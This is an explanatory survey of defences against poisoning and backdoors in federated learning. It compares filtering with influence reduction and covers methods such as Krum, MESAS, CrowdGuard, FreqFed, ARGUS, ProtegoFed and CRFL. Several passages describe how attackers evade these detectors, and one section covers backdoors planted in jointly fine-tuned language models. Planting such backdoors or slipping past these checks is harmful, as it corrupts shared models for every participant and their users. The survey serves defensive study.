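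Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 to be less than n and all honest updates to come from the same distribution. The honest updates must also vary little compared with the length of the ideal update. With seven clients and two attackers, the typical variation must be below about 14% of that length. In the example it is about 30%, so the guarantee did not apply, although Krum still chose an honest update. This condition gets harder to meet late in training, when the ideal update shrinks but the random variation remains. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where its error is almost flat.

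Krum discards all but one update in every round, even when nobody attacks. Multi-Krum discards fewer. The server selects an update with Krum, removes it from the list, repeats this until it has m updates, and averages them. The proof requires n − m to be greater than 2f + 2. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, m can be at most 9, so the server still discards at least seven of the 16 honest updates. A faster version calculates the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores, but Blanchard and colleagues did not prove a guarantee for it. In the seven-client example, averaging the three lowest-scoring updates gives 1.03, which is much closer to the honest average than Krum's 1.2.

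### Several measurements at once

An attacker can get past Krum by imitating only one property of honest updates. MESAS, the filter by Krauß and Dmitrienko, checks six properties. The table shows their values for a tiny model whose parameters change from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (1.1, 2.0, 2.7, 4.2) during a client's training.

| Measurement | Meaning | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUCL | Length of the update | 0.37 |
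| COS | 1 minus the cosine similarity of the new and old models | 0.0023 |
| COUNT | Number of parameters that increased | 2 |
| VAR | Variance of the new model's parameters | 1.29 |
| MIN | Smallest change other than zero | 0.1 |
| MAX | Largest change | 0.3 |

The server calculates all six for the whole model and for each layer, because a backdoor confined to one layer may hardly affect the whole-model values.

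For each measurement, the server treats the median as honest, which is reasonable if most clients are. It then compares how far the values on each side lie from the median. Suppose nine clients send updates with lengths of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The median is 2.2. The four shorter updates are 0.25 away from it on average, and the four longer ones are 1.35 away. If all the clients were honest, these two averages should be roughly equal.

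MESAS uses three standard statistical tests to compare the means, variances and overall distributions of the two sides. It also checks for individual values more than three standard deviations from the mean. If any check is significant, the server splits the values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one as malicious. Here it would mark the four clients with the longer updates.

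After checking all six measurements, the server removes the marked clients and repeats the tests on the rest until none gives a significant result. Repeating the process helps when attackers use different methods, because one group's very long updates may hide a second group's slightly unusual ones until the server has removed the first group. In a round without an attack, the tests should find nothing, so the server should keep every update, whereas Krum discards updates even then.

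An attacker will find it difficult to keep every measurement normal because changing one usually changes another. If the client in the table doubles its update, EUCL doubles to 0.75 and COS rises fourfold to 0.0092. An update with a normal length and angle might still increase an unusual number of parameters, which COUNT would detect. An attacker who corrects the variance by changing a few parameters a lot will probably produce an unusual MAX.

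Some of the measurements are also hard for the attacker to include in training. Training adjusts parameters by calculating how a small change would affect the result, but a small change usually has no effect on COUNT, which depends only on whether each parameter has increased. MIN and MAX each depend on a single parameter, so correcting that one leaves the next most extreme parameter in place.

When Krauß and Dmitrienko attacked their own filter, they imitated honest values of COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX simultaneously. In a few experiments they also matched VAR, but this greatly reduced main-task accuracy, and they never matched COUNT in addition to the other five. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the six measurements make an attack harder. An attacker could presumably replace COUNT with a smooth approximation during training, and Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge that better ways of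 pursuing several goals at once might succeed.

In tests with 20 clients, MESAS classified 95% of them correctly when attackers assigned random labels, and all of them when attackers reversed their models' signs or added noise. It took about 24 seconds per round, compared with 0.12 seconds for plain averaging. Its main weakness is that the server's operator has to choose a significance level, which sets how strong the statistical evidence must be. Krauß and Dmitrienko used 0.0001 when clients had similar data and 0.03 when their data differed greatly. The server cannot see the data, so the operator may have to guess which level is appropriate.

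Some filters focus on one part of the model. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* describes a 2025 method that clusters clients by features of their updates to the output layer to find attackers who flip several labels. Checking that layer makes sense because Krauß and Dmitrienko found that label flipping caused extreme changes there. But an attacker who knows this can copy the layer from an honest model.

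### Clients that test one another's models

CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues, examines how a model behaves on real data. The server usually has no suitable data, so each client receives the other clients' newly trained models and runs its own examples through them.

In CrowdGuard, clients check the outputs of every layer of a model, including the hidden layers between the input and the answer. Checking only the final answers would not be enough, since a backdoored model is supposed to answer ordinary inputs correctly. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor must change how some layers respond, even to ordinary inputs, so the clients don't need to know the trigger or have examples of it.

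For each example, CrowdGuard measures how far a layer's output has moved from the global model's output. It divides this distance by the same distance for the checking client's own model, subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign it had before squaring. Suppose the client's own model has moved by 0.50, another honest model by 0.55 and a poisoned one by 1.00. The ratios are 1, 1.1 and 2. Subtracting 1 gives 0, 0.1 and 1, and squaring gives 0, 0.01 and 1, which nearly removes the small difference between the honest models but keeps the poisoned model's large one.

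The client repeats this for changes in direction, averages the results separately for each label, and reduces them to one number per model. It then applies statistical tests and repeated pruning, much as MESAS later did, and votes on which models are malicious.

Malicious clients also vote, so if 49 of 100 clients are malicious, one or two mistaken honest votes could overturn a simple majority. The server therefore divides the clients into two clusters according to their complete lists of votes and drops the smaller cluster. It then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster. An honest client that misjudges one model has a slightly different list from the others, so the server ignores its list.

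Sending models to other clients creates a privacy risk, because a curious client could infer something about the data a model was trained on. CrowdGuard therefore runs the checks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read. Participants can verify remotely which program is running there before they send it a model. The server also handles the models inside protected hardware. The protected hardware keeps the models secret but does not guarantee honest votes, because a malicious client can still feed the program false data.

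Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard with different backdoors, data distributions and proportions of malicious clients, up to 49%. It classified every model correctly in all the settings they list, except in the first round when training started from a random model. On average, a client needed 29.5 seconds to check 20 models in protected hardware.

Having every client check every other client's model is practical for a group of hospitals. With 20 clients, there are 380 checks. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, there would be about 42 million. A small group of clients could do the checking instead, but most of that group would then need to be honest, which is a stronger assumption than an honest majority overall.

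### Frequency content

In *FreqFed*, Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues treat a model's parameters as a signal, like a sound recording. Their filter applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list or grid of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The list (5, 5, 5, 5) contains only the lowest frequency, while (5, −5, 5, −5) consists mostly of high ones. Image compression uses the same transform because the low frequencies usually carry most of the information.

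In FreqFed, the server arranges each client's parameters in a square grid, transforms the grid and keeps only the low frequencies. For a 100 by 100 grid, this leaves 1,326 of the 10,000 numbers. The server then compares the directions of these shortened lists, groups similar ones with a clustering method called HDBSCAN, and averages the models in the largest cluster. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, so the server needs no estimate of the number of attackers. FreqFed works only if the honest clients form the largest cluster, and it can fail once half of the clients are malicious.

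Fereidooni and colleagues look at low frequencies because these contain most of a model's energy (the sum of its squared values) and because neural networks tend to learn low-frequency patterns first. They expect a backdoor to shift some of this energy because it adds a pattern that the honest data do not contain.

This explanation is not entirely convincing. Neighbouring pixels in a photo usually have similar colours, but the order of neurons in a layer is largely arbitrary, so a smooth pattern across neighbouring parameters may not mean anything. The method may still work, because all clients start from the same global model and keep its parameters in the same order, so the transform gives the server consistent, shorter summaries of the models to compare.

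One experiment supports the focus on low frequencies. After every pass through the training data, the attacker replaced its model's low frequencies with those of an honest model and tried to build the backdoor in the high ones. Backdoor accuracy was 0% even when the server used no defence. In many other tests, including ones on text, speech and network traffic, FreqFed reduced backdoor accuracy to 0%. These figures measure the finished model, so they do not show how many honest clients the filter discarded during training.

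### Behaviour over several rounds

A client's history can provide a signal missing from its latest update. According to Krauß and Dmitrienko, FLDetector predicts each client's update from stored global models and updates. An honest client trains on the same data each time, so its updates should change predictably as the model changes. If the server predicts +0.40 for two clients and they send +0.38 and −0.30, the prediction errors are 0.02 and 0.70.

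After a warm-up period, an FLDetector server clusters the clients by the size of their errors and treats those with unusually large errors as malicious. FLDetector needs a lot of storage, and attackers can act freely during the warm-up. It also assumes that attackers are less predictable than honest clients, which PoisonedFL exploited.

FL-LTD, the loss-trend method mentioned earlier, needs much less information. Each client reports its loss, and the server calculates how much it has changed since the previous round:

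change = |new loss − old loss| / old loss

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A fall in loss from 0.50 to 0.45 is a relative change of 0.1, which is normal progress. A rise from 0.50 to 2.00 is a relative change of 3, which could mean the client is poisoning the model. The server also flags a client whose loss hardly changes while it is still high, because the client may not be training properly.

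FL-LTD uses the losses that clients report to decide when to reduce a client's weight for several rounds. A server could use the same signal for filtering by setting the weight to zero, but the signal is weak because an attacker can poison its update and still report a plausible loss.

The test of FL-LTD did not cover this case. Five clients trained a digit classifier for 20 rounds, and one of them manipulated the loss it reported. Accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain averaging. Plain averaging does not use reported losses, so it is hard to see how false reports alone could have lowered accuracy that much.

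### Recovering the trigger

A filter can also search for the backdoor itself. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) does this for decentralised learning, the same serverless setting as gradient purification. Backdoors can spread quickly in such a network. In one test with 16 clients, a single attacker's backdoor eventually worked on more than 60% of triggered images on average, and on more than 80% in the models of the attacker's direct neighbours.

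The ARGUS filter looks for triggers that are small patches in an image. When a client receives a model, it takes a few of its own images and searches for a patch that makes the model give the same wrong label to many of them. It does this for every possible label and flags the model if the best patch works on enough of the images.

This step comes from DeTrigger, a method for federated learning with a server, and produces many false alarms when clients have different data. If a neighbour has mostly pictures of cats, its model may be so biased towards "cat" that almost any disturbance leads to that prediction. ARGUS therefore collects the patches that the sender's other neighbours found. If the backdoor is real, their patches should be similar because they are all looking for the same trigger. In a false alarm, each client's patch depends on its own images and looks more or less random.

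Suppose a client flags a model and asks three of the sender's other neighbours about it. ARGUS scores the visual similarity of the recovered patches, where 1 means identical. For the CIFAR-10 images, it counts a score of at least about 0.42 as a match. Biswas and colleagues derive this threshold by simulating 10,000 pairs of random patches, so they don't need to know the real trigger. If the three scores are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 and the rule requires two confirmations, the client rejects the model.

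The number of confirmations has to exceed the number of attackers expected among the neighbours. Otherwise, attackers could confirm a false alarm and get an honest client rejected. Every client must also have enough honest neighbours to confirm a real backdoor.

Across three image datasets, ARGUS reduced backdoor accuracy from over 70% to below 7%. Main-task accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that achieved by an ideal filter given the attackers' identities. Part of that gap probably comes from benign models that ARGUS rejected.

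### Excluding and banning attackers

If a filter rejects exactly the poisoned updates, their weight is zero and the new model is the same as if the attackers had not taken part in that round. The server also does not need to add noise, so honest clients' updates remain intact.

In one round tested by Krauß and Dmitrienko, nine of 20 clients sent backdoored models. With MESAS, the new global model had 63.57% main-task accuracy and 1.85% backdoor accuracy, the same as when they averaged only the honest models. With clipping and noise, main-task accuracy was 50.78%.

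Once a malicious client is correctly detected, it can also be banned, which saves the work of checking it again. ARGUS bans clients in stages. Each client starts by trusting its neighbours, and suspects a neighbour after rejecting its models a set number of times in a row. The client ignores a suspected neighbour's models but keeps checking them. If it rejects more of them within a fixed period, it bans the neighbour permanently. Otherwise, it trusts the neighbour again.

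Requiring several consecutive rejections before banning a client makes accidental bans much less likely if the filter's mistakes are independent. For example, if a filter wrongly rejects an honest client in 1% of rounds, the chance of three mistakes in any particular run of three rounds is one in a million. But mistakes are often not independent. A client with unusual data may look suspicious in every round, so requiring more rejections will not necessarily protect it.

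### What the server has to see

Almost all these filters need access to individual updates or models, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. CrowdGuard handles this conflict by inspecting models inside protected hardware. FedGT, which the FL-LTD paper mentions, borrows from group testing, a way of finding a few faulty items by testing them in batches. For example, if the server can see only the combined updates of overlapping groups of clients, and groups AB and AC look poisoned but BC does not, A is the likely attacker. This reveals less about each client than inspecting every update, but more than a single sum of all updates.

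A filter needs access to a signal that distinguishes poisoned updates from honest ones trained on unusual data. Agreement between neighbours about a specific trigger is stronger evidence of an attack than an update's unusual length or direction. However, ARGUS looks for small patches, and a backdoor that responds to green cars doesn't use one.

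## How filtering fails

Suppose a server receives 20 updates, nine of them (45%) poisoned. The table shows the poisoned updates' share of the total weight if the server discards every update it flags, and if it instead cuts each flagged update's weight to a tenth.

| Updates flagged | Poisoned share after filtering | Poisoned share after reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 9 poisoned, no honest | 0% | 7.6% |
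| 8 poisoned, no honest | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| 8 poisoned, 4 honest | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| No poisoned, 7 honest | 69.2% | 65.7% |

A filter that misses one of the nine poisoned updates leaves the attackers with 1/12 of the weight, or 8.3%. Reweighting that correctly flags all nine leaves them with about the same share, 0.9/11.9, or 7.6%. This comparison favours reweighting, because a server that had identified all nine could have removed them. If both defences flag the same updates, filtering leaves less poison as long as the server flags a larger fraction of the poisoned updates than of the honest ones.

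If the server does the opposite, both defences are worse than no defence, and filtering is worse than influence reduction. Even a less extreme mistake than the one in the last row can do harm. A filter that discards three of the nine poisoned updates and four of the 11 honest ones raises the poisoned share from 45% to 46%, or six of the remaining 13.

Krauß and Dmitrienko trace the errors of filters to two main causes: attackers who adapt to the defence, and honest clients with unusual data.

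### Poisoned updates that pass

In the example, the weight of the one poisoned update that the filter missed rises from 5% to 8.3%. An adaptive attacker therefore has good reason to weaken the attack somewhat so that its update looks ordinary.

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* describes an attack that builds a backdoor gradually, using updates that a defence can mistake for honest ones. In the tests, three of the ten clients in each round were malicious, for 300 rounds. The attack succeeded against all ten defences tested, most of which were filters. The filters discarded some of the poisoned updates, and in some rounds all of them, but they also frequently rejected honest updates, which would have helped to correct the model. Clipping also failed, with and without noise, which suggests that poisoned updates that resemble honest ones are a problem for influence reduction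 as well as filtering.

The same paper shows how much damage a filter can allow by failing in a single round. In its test, the FreqFed filter ran for 300 rounds against an older attack, which scales up its updates to replace the whole model. FreqFed removed every poisoned update in 299 rounds. In the other round, it admitted all three poisoned updates and rejected all seven honest ones. The attackers came close to replacing the model and implanted two of the three backdoors they tried.

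A filter can keep the updates of three attackers and reject those of seven honest clients. FreqFed keeps the largest cluster of similar updates, and its clustering method can leave an update out of every cluster. Suppose the honest clients' data varies so much that four of their updates form two pairs and the other three fit no cluster. Three attackers with a common goal then form the largest cluster. An honest majority of clients therefore doesn't guarantee that the largest cluster is honest. In tests with another attack, FreqFed selected only poisoned updates in some rounds, which the paper attributes to this clustering method.

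### Honest clients that look like outliers

How client data differ affects how often a filter makes such mistakes. Krauß and Dmitrienko distinguish two cases. In the easier one, every client's data are unbalanced in a similar way, so honest updates still resemble one another. All the clients might have many pictures of cats and few of trucks, for example. In the harder case, which they call inter-client non-IID, the imbalance differs between clients, and some clients may have no examples of certain classes. They consider this case the most realistic, and found that none of the nine existing defences they tested withstood it.

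*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that filtering can fail even when every client is honest. If 51 clients send +1 and 50 send −1, the average is about 0.01. Krum keeps a single update, and it returns +1 because the clients that sent +1 have slightly more near neighbours. The median is also +1. Both rules ignore almost half of the clients, and if the same clients are in the minority every round, the model never learns from them.

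Karimireddy and colleagues confirmed this failure on handwritten digits, with each client holding mostly one digit and the most common digit 500 times as frequent as the rarest. Without any attack, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. They explain that the models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits. The accuracy figures understate the problem, because the test images had the same imbalance, so a model could score well while failing on every rare digit.

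An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending any false updates. In the "mimic" attack from the same paper, all the malicious clients copy one honest client. With 20 honest clients and five attackers, the copied client's data account for 24% of a plain average, compared with 5% without the attack. The attack harms Krum far more, because the copies are very close to one another, which improves their scores. In a digit-recognition test where each honest client again held mostly one digit, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, compared with 93% for plain averaging.

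Karimireddy and colleagues argue that no filter can remove these updates, since each is identical to an honest one. Exact copies are easy to detect, however. FoolsGold would reduce their weight, but it would also penalise the honest client whose update the attackers copied.

Their remedy is bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies its usual defence to the group averages. If a client that sends +1 is paired with one that sends −1, their average is 0, which the server can then select. However, one poisoned update contaminates its whole group. Five attackers among 25 clients make up 20% of the updates, but with groups of two they can contaminate five of the 13 groups, or 38%. Groups of two raised Krum's accuracy from 37% to 53% under the mimic attack, and from 89.9% to 93.3% on the unbalanced digits without an attack. Krum still performed worse than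 plain averaging in both tests.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found a mistake in the original analysis of Krum. Krum chooses which update to keep after seeing all of them, but the analysis treats that update as if the server had picked its sender in advance. An update chosen after seeing them all can be much further from the honest average. Their new proof, for Krum with bucketing, requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be malicious.

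### Giving outliers a smaller weight

The main argument for reweighting is that filtering can exclude honest clients whose data differ greatly from the majority's. Xu and Shu (2024), in *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning*, call the usual method "hard" filtering because the server accepts each update fully or not at all. They propose "soft" filtering, which gives outliers less weight instead of excluding them, so those honest clients can still influence the model.

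Their method, MinVar, chooses weights w_i that are at least zero, add up to 1 and minimise

Σ ‖w_i u_i − m‖² + λ Σ w_i²,

where u_i is client i's update and m is the mean of the weighted updates w_i u_i. The first term reduces the weight of updates that stand out. The second prevents the weights from becoming too unequal, and the constant λ sets its strength.

Suppose three clients send +1 and a fourth sends −1. Influence reduction with λ = 1 gives the first three clients weights of 0.3 each and the fourth a weight of 0.1, so the combined update is 0.8. A filter that rejects the fourth client returns 1.0. Which result is better depends on whether the fourth client is malicious.

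| Fourth client | Honest average | Error with MinVar | Error with filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, with rare data | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Malicious | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Soft weighting protects the honest outlier better than filtering does, but it also leaves a malicious outlier with a tenth of the weight. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so it must give either outlier the same weight and can only choose how large that weight is. If λ is 0.5 or less in this example, the fourth client's weight is exactly zero and MinVar becomes a filter.

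In practice, MinVar also came close to filtering. When Xu and Shu trained image classifiers on non-IID data, it gave near-zero weights to attackers who sent extreme updates. The defence was weaker when the poisoned updates looked ordinary, especially when almost half of the clients were malicious. Soft weighting therefore doesn't solve the problem of missed poison, because an update that doesn't stand out keeps a substantial weight under this rule too.

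Their evidence against hard filtering comes mostly from comparisons with Bulyan, which lowered accuracy even when nobody attacked. They attribute this to Bulyan discarding honest clients whose data differs from other clients' data. Bulyan is a strict defence that works only when fewer than a quarter of clients are malicious, so its poor results don't show that a less strict filter, such as MESAS, would do as badly.

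### A limit that applies to both defences

In the four-client example, the server has to give the same answer whether the fourth client is honest or malicious. The right answer is 0.5 in one case and 1.0 in the other. The safest choice is 0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 either way, and any other choice is further off in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general limit. Their theorem concerns gradients, which describe how steeply, and in which direction, a model's error changes as its parameters change. A client that takes one small training step sends an update proportional to its gradient. Suppose a share δ of the clients are malicious, and the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is ζ² on average. For any training method, there is then a problem on which the final model's gradient has a squared length of at least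 about

δζ²,

leaving out a constant. The gradient at the best possible model is zero, so this measures how far training falls short. The limit covers every rule that the server could use, soft or hard.

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. In a simple example, there are 100 clients and a model with one parameter, x. The best value of x is 0 for 90 clients and 10 for the other ten. Moving x away from a client's best value reduces accuracy at the same rate for every client.

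If everyone is honest, the best compromise is x = 1, the average of the preferred values. If the ten unusual clients are attackers pretending to have such data, the best value is 0. The server receives the same updates in both situations, so it must end up with the same x. If it chooses 0.5, it is wrong by 0.5 in either case. A filter that discards the ten clients gets x = 0, which is wrong by 1 if they are honest. Plain averaging gets x = 1, which is wrong by 1 if they are malicious.

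More rounds of training can't improve on this limit, because they give the server no new way to tell the two situations apart. When all clients draw their data from the same distribution, momentum can expose a steady malicious push. But a client with permanently unusual data also pushes steadily, and averaging its updates over more rounds doesn't make them look typical.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some methods reach the limit up to constant factors. These include Krum with bucketing, which discards most updates, and the geometric median with bucketing, which keeps them all. Both need momentum to reduce random variation. So in the worst case, neither filtering nor influence reduction has a fundamental advantage in how well the model learns its main task. The theorem does not cover backdoors, and the two approaches could still perform very differently on ordinary problems.

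The argument assumes that the server learns only from its clients. If the server also had trustworthy examples of the rare data, it could check whether the ten unusual clients were honest. Such examples are hardest to get for the clients who most need this check, because a server that already had good data from a rare dialect would have less need of the people who speak it.

A larger model can also help. A single parameter has to be a compromise between the two groups of clients, but a model with more parameters may be able to fit both, for instance by using one parameter for common words and another for dialect words. As training approaches such a solution, all the honest gradients shrink towards zero, so they differ less from each other and an attacker's gradient stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model, as long as the differences between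 honest gradients shrink fast enough and there aren't too many attackers. They consider this realistic for modern neural networks, which usually have more parameters than they need. But the extra parameters can also encode hidden behaviour, so a larger model may help the main task without protecting against backdoors.

*Robust Distributed Learning*, a later paper, argues that a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ excludes even basic problems such as fitting a straight line to data, where clients' gradients can move further apart as the model moves away from the solution. The paper instead uses a more flexible measure of disagreement, and proves a new lower limit on the error together with a method that matches it. It also shows that when client data differ, the largest share of attackers a defence can tolerate is below one half, so the usual assumption of an honest majority may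 not be enough.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the estimate is wrong.

Filtering can fail badly when the server underestimates the number of attackers. Suppose five clients send 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1,000 and 1,000. The last two are malicious, but the server expects only one attacker, so its trimmed mean drops one value at each end. The remaining values average about 333, and the attackers can make this average as large as they like. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule can meet its guarantee for the expected number of attackers and still have unlimited error when there is one more. This doesn't apply to rules that don't use an estimate, such as the median and geometric median.

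An estimate that is too high costs accuracy. If n clients include f attackers and the server protects itself against f̂, then the worst-case squared error of the aggregate is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

times the honest spread, here the average squared distance of honest updates from their own average. The table gives this factor for 20 clients.

| Actual attackers | Server expects 4 | Server expects 6 | Server expects 9 |
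| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| 6 | No guarantee | 0.75 | 1.80 |

The top row shows that defending against attackers causes error even when nobody attacks. In one example, all 20 clients are honest, and 16 send 0 while four send 1. A server that has to withstand any four attackers must return 0, because the four could be malicious and the other 16 agree. The true average is 0.2, so ignoring the honest minority produces a squared error of 0.04. Dividing this by the honest clients' spread of 0.16 gives the factor of 0.25 in the table.

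Chen and colleagues show that a version of Krum comes within a constant factor of 84 of this limit, so the limit is more useful for showing how the error grows than for predicting its size. Their version first replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, which reduces the differences between honest clients' updates. The analysis covers attacks on the model's overall performance but not backdoors.

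They recommend an estimate as close as possible to the true number of attackers without falling below it. That is difficult when the server picks clients at random, because the number of attackers changes from round to round. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten, so it gets two attackers on average. If it prepares for two, it will face more in about 32% of rounds. If it prepares for four, it will face more in only one round in forty, but the factor in a round with two attackers triples from 0.33 to 1. Filters such as MESAS and FreqFed avoid this choice.

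### Poison spread across honest clients

Honest clients can also poison the model if they unknowingly train on poisoned data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, study this problem in organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model. The organisations might collect examples from their users or other outside sources, and some of the people supplying them may have planted a backdoor.

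In the main tests, 25 honest clients each had a training set with 10% poisoned examples. Discarding clients can't help, because if the server rejects 12, the remaining 13 still have 10% poisoned data. Reweighting clients has the same problem, since the weighted average of their poisoned shares is 10% whatever the weights. A filter also has no majority of clean updates to compare the rest with.

The experiments largely support this. On a set of conversational questions, four backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered inputs without a defence, and on at least 95% with either Krum or FreqFed. Results were similar in most of the other tests. In one of the exceptions, both defences reduced backdoor accuracy from 99% to about 20%, so a filter may occasionally help a server even in this setting.

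When only some clients have poisoned data, a filter may be able to find them, but discarding their updates is wasteful. If 10% of a client's examples are poisoned, the server also loses the contribution of the 90% that are clean.

ProtegoFed filters the training examples instead of the updates. Before training, each client calculates each example's gradient, applies the same kind of frequency transform as FreqFed, and groups similar examples. A single client may have too few examples to group reliably, or so many poisoned ones that they form its largest group. Each client therefore sends the server the centre of its largest group. The server clusters these centres and returns the average of the main cluster as a reference. Each client then groups its examples again with the reference included, and trains only on those in the same group as the reference.

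Filtering reduced backdoor accuracy to zero in the 16 main tests. In its hardest case, the filter found 92% of the poisoned examples, and about a quarter of the examples it discarded were clean. The remaining poison made up roughly 1% of the training data. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that backdoor behaviour began to appear at around 2%, which may explain why the missed examples did no measurable harm. On entirely clean data, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

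The method depends on most clients having mostly clean data, or at least on the clean centres forming the largest cluster. It also depends on clients being honest, because each client filters its own examples and a malicious one can skip that step. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining the method with a defence that checks the updates.

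## Where limiting influence is the right tool

A server that limits every client's influence doesn't need to tell poisoned updates from honest ones, so it can defend against poison in updates it cannot inspect and poison that has slipped past a filter. Under some conditions, this defence can also be proven to work.

### Proving that a prediction cannot change

A small change to a model's parameters often leaves its answers unchanged. A certificate proves that, for a given input, no attack up to a certain size could have changed the prediction. Some poison can therefore stay in the model, as long as it is too weak to change the predictions.

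*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early certificate against backdoors in federated learning. In each round, the server combines the updates as usual, clips the global model (not the individual updates) to a maximum length ρ, and adds random noise to every parameter. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model. Each copy classifies the input, and the server returns the most common answer.

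If the poisoned model is close to the model that clean training would have produced, noise blurs the difference between them, so their noisy copies vote in nearly the same way and the winning label can change only if the vote is close. Suppose 760 of 1,000 noisy copies classify a digit as 7 and 40 classify it as 1. After allowing about six percentage points for sampling error, the server can rely on the true vote share being at least 70% for 7 and at most 10% for 1. If the vote were 960 to 10, the certificate would cover an attack about 1.4 times as large.

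The size of an attack here means how much the attacker alters each poisoned training example, for instance by adding a trigger to an image. The largest size that the certificate covers is called the radius. For R identical attackers, the formula simplifies to

radius = K σ / (R w γ),

where σ is the noise level in the round of the attack, w is each attacker's weight and γ is the factor by which each attacker scales up its update. K collects everything else, including how clear the vote is and how the attackers train.

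Halving the attackers' weight therefore doubles the radius, which is a provable benefit of reweighting. But the radius depends on the product of w and γ, so an attacker can offset a lower weight with a longer update, as in Blanchard and colleagues' lemma. CRFL doesn't clip individual updates, so its certificates hold only for an assumed value of γ.

Xie, Chen and colleagues also combined CRFL with the geometric median and obtained much larger radii, because the attackers received very low weights. These radii may not be strict guarantees, because the formula treats the weights as fixed, whereas the geometric median's weights depend on what the attackers send.

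The proof also makes strong assumptions about the model and the attackers. The model's error must be convex, or shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of neural networks. All the attackers must attack only once, in the same round, and behave honestly in every other round. The tests used logistic regression, a simple model that meets the first condition, on handwritten characters and loan records. They also used a constant derived for attacks that change the features of training examples but not their labels, while a backdoor attack normally changes both.

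In theory, honest training after the attack enlarges the radius without limit. Each clean round shrinks the possible difference between the poisoned and clean models by a factor that depends on ρ/σ. If ρ is twice σ, 100 clean rounds make the radius about ten times as large. However, a digit classifier of this kind has about 7,850 parameters, so at that ratio the noise vector would be about 44 times as long as the model's parameter vector. At more practical noise levels the factor is almost exactly 1, so each round barely shrinks the difference, and in the experiments the largest radius did not grow with further training.

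Adding more noise certifies the model against larger attacks but makes it less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports the same trade-off in tests of CRFL against a backdoor attack called F3BA. With enough noise for the certified radius to cover the trigger in every round, CRFL stopped the attack, but the model became far less accurate.

A newer approach bases its guarantee directly on differential privacy, which limits how much one training example can change the probability of any outcome. Suppose a randomised training process gives an input the right label 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1, each poisoned example can multiply the wrong label's probability by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Sixteen poisoned examples can raise it to at most 49.5%, so the right label remains more likely, but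 seventeen could raise it to 54.7%, at which point the right label is no longer guaranteed.

Most practical methods also need a second parameter, δ, which allows for a small probability that the limit fails. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tracks how ε and δ trade off when both training and prediction involve randomness. The resulting certificates cover an attacker who both poisons the training data and alters the input at prediction time. The experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, used central training, so they do not yet provide a guarantee for federated learning.

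### Certificates from voting

Voting can provide a guarantee without noise or assumptions about the shape of the error. In FLCert, one of the defences in the PoisonedFL tests, groups of clients train separate models that vote on each answer. This limits influence because every client takes part but can affect only one vote. The guarantee holds even if a malicious client takes over its group's model completely.

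Suppose 15 of 20 models read a digit as 7, three read it as 1, and two give other answers. Each attacker can turn one vote for 7 into a vote for 1, which cuts the lead by two. Five attackers can cut the lead to 10 votes against 8, so the answer is still 7. A sixth could force a tie at 9 votes each, which the system settles in favour of the lower digit, 1.

FLCert assigns clients to groups at random, so some groups may have no examples of certain digits. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making each group as varied as possible. Every client first trains for one pass through its data, and the server uses the resulting updates to estimate which clients have similar data. It then spreads similar clients across groups.

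The experiment used 100 clients, each holding 50 images of only two digits. Both methods used 20 groups and were about 90% accurate without attackers. The table shows how many malicious clients each method could tolerate while still guaranteeing a given level of accuracy.

| Guaranteed accuracy | CARVY-FL | FLCert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 80% | 5 | 2 |
| Over 60% | 9 | 3 |
| Over 40% | 9 | 4 |
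| Over 20% | 9 | 5 |

A single global model had a guaranteed accuracy of nearly 0% with one malicious client. The proof could not exclude a drop to that level, but an attacker would not necessarily cause one.

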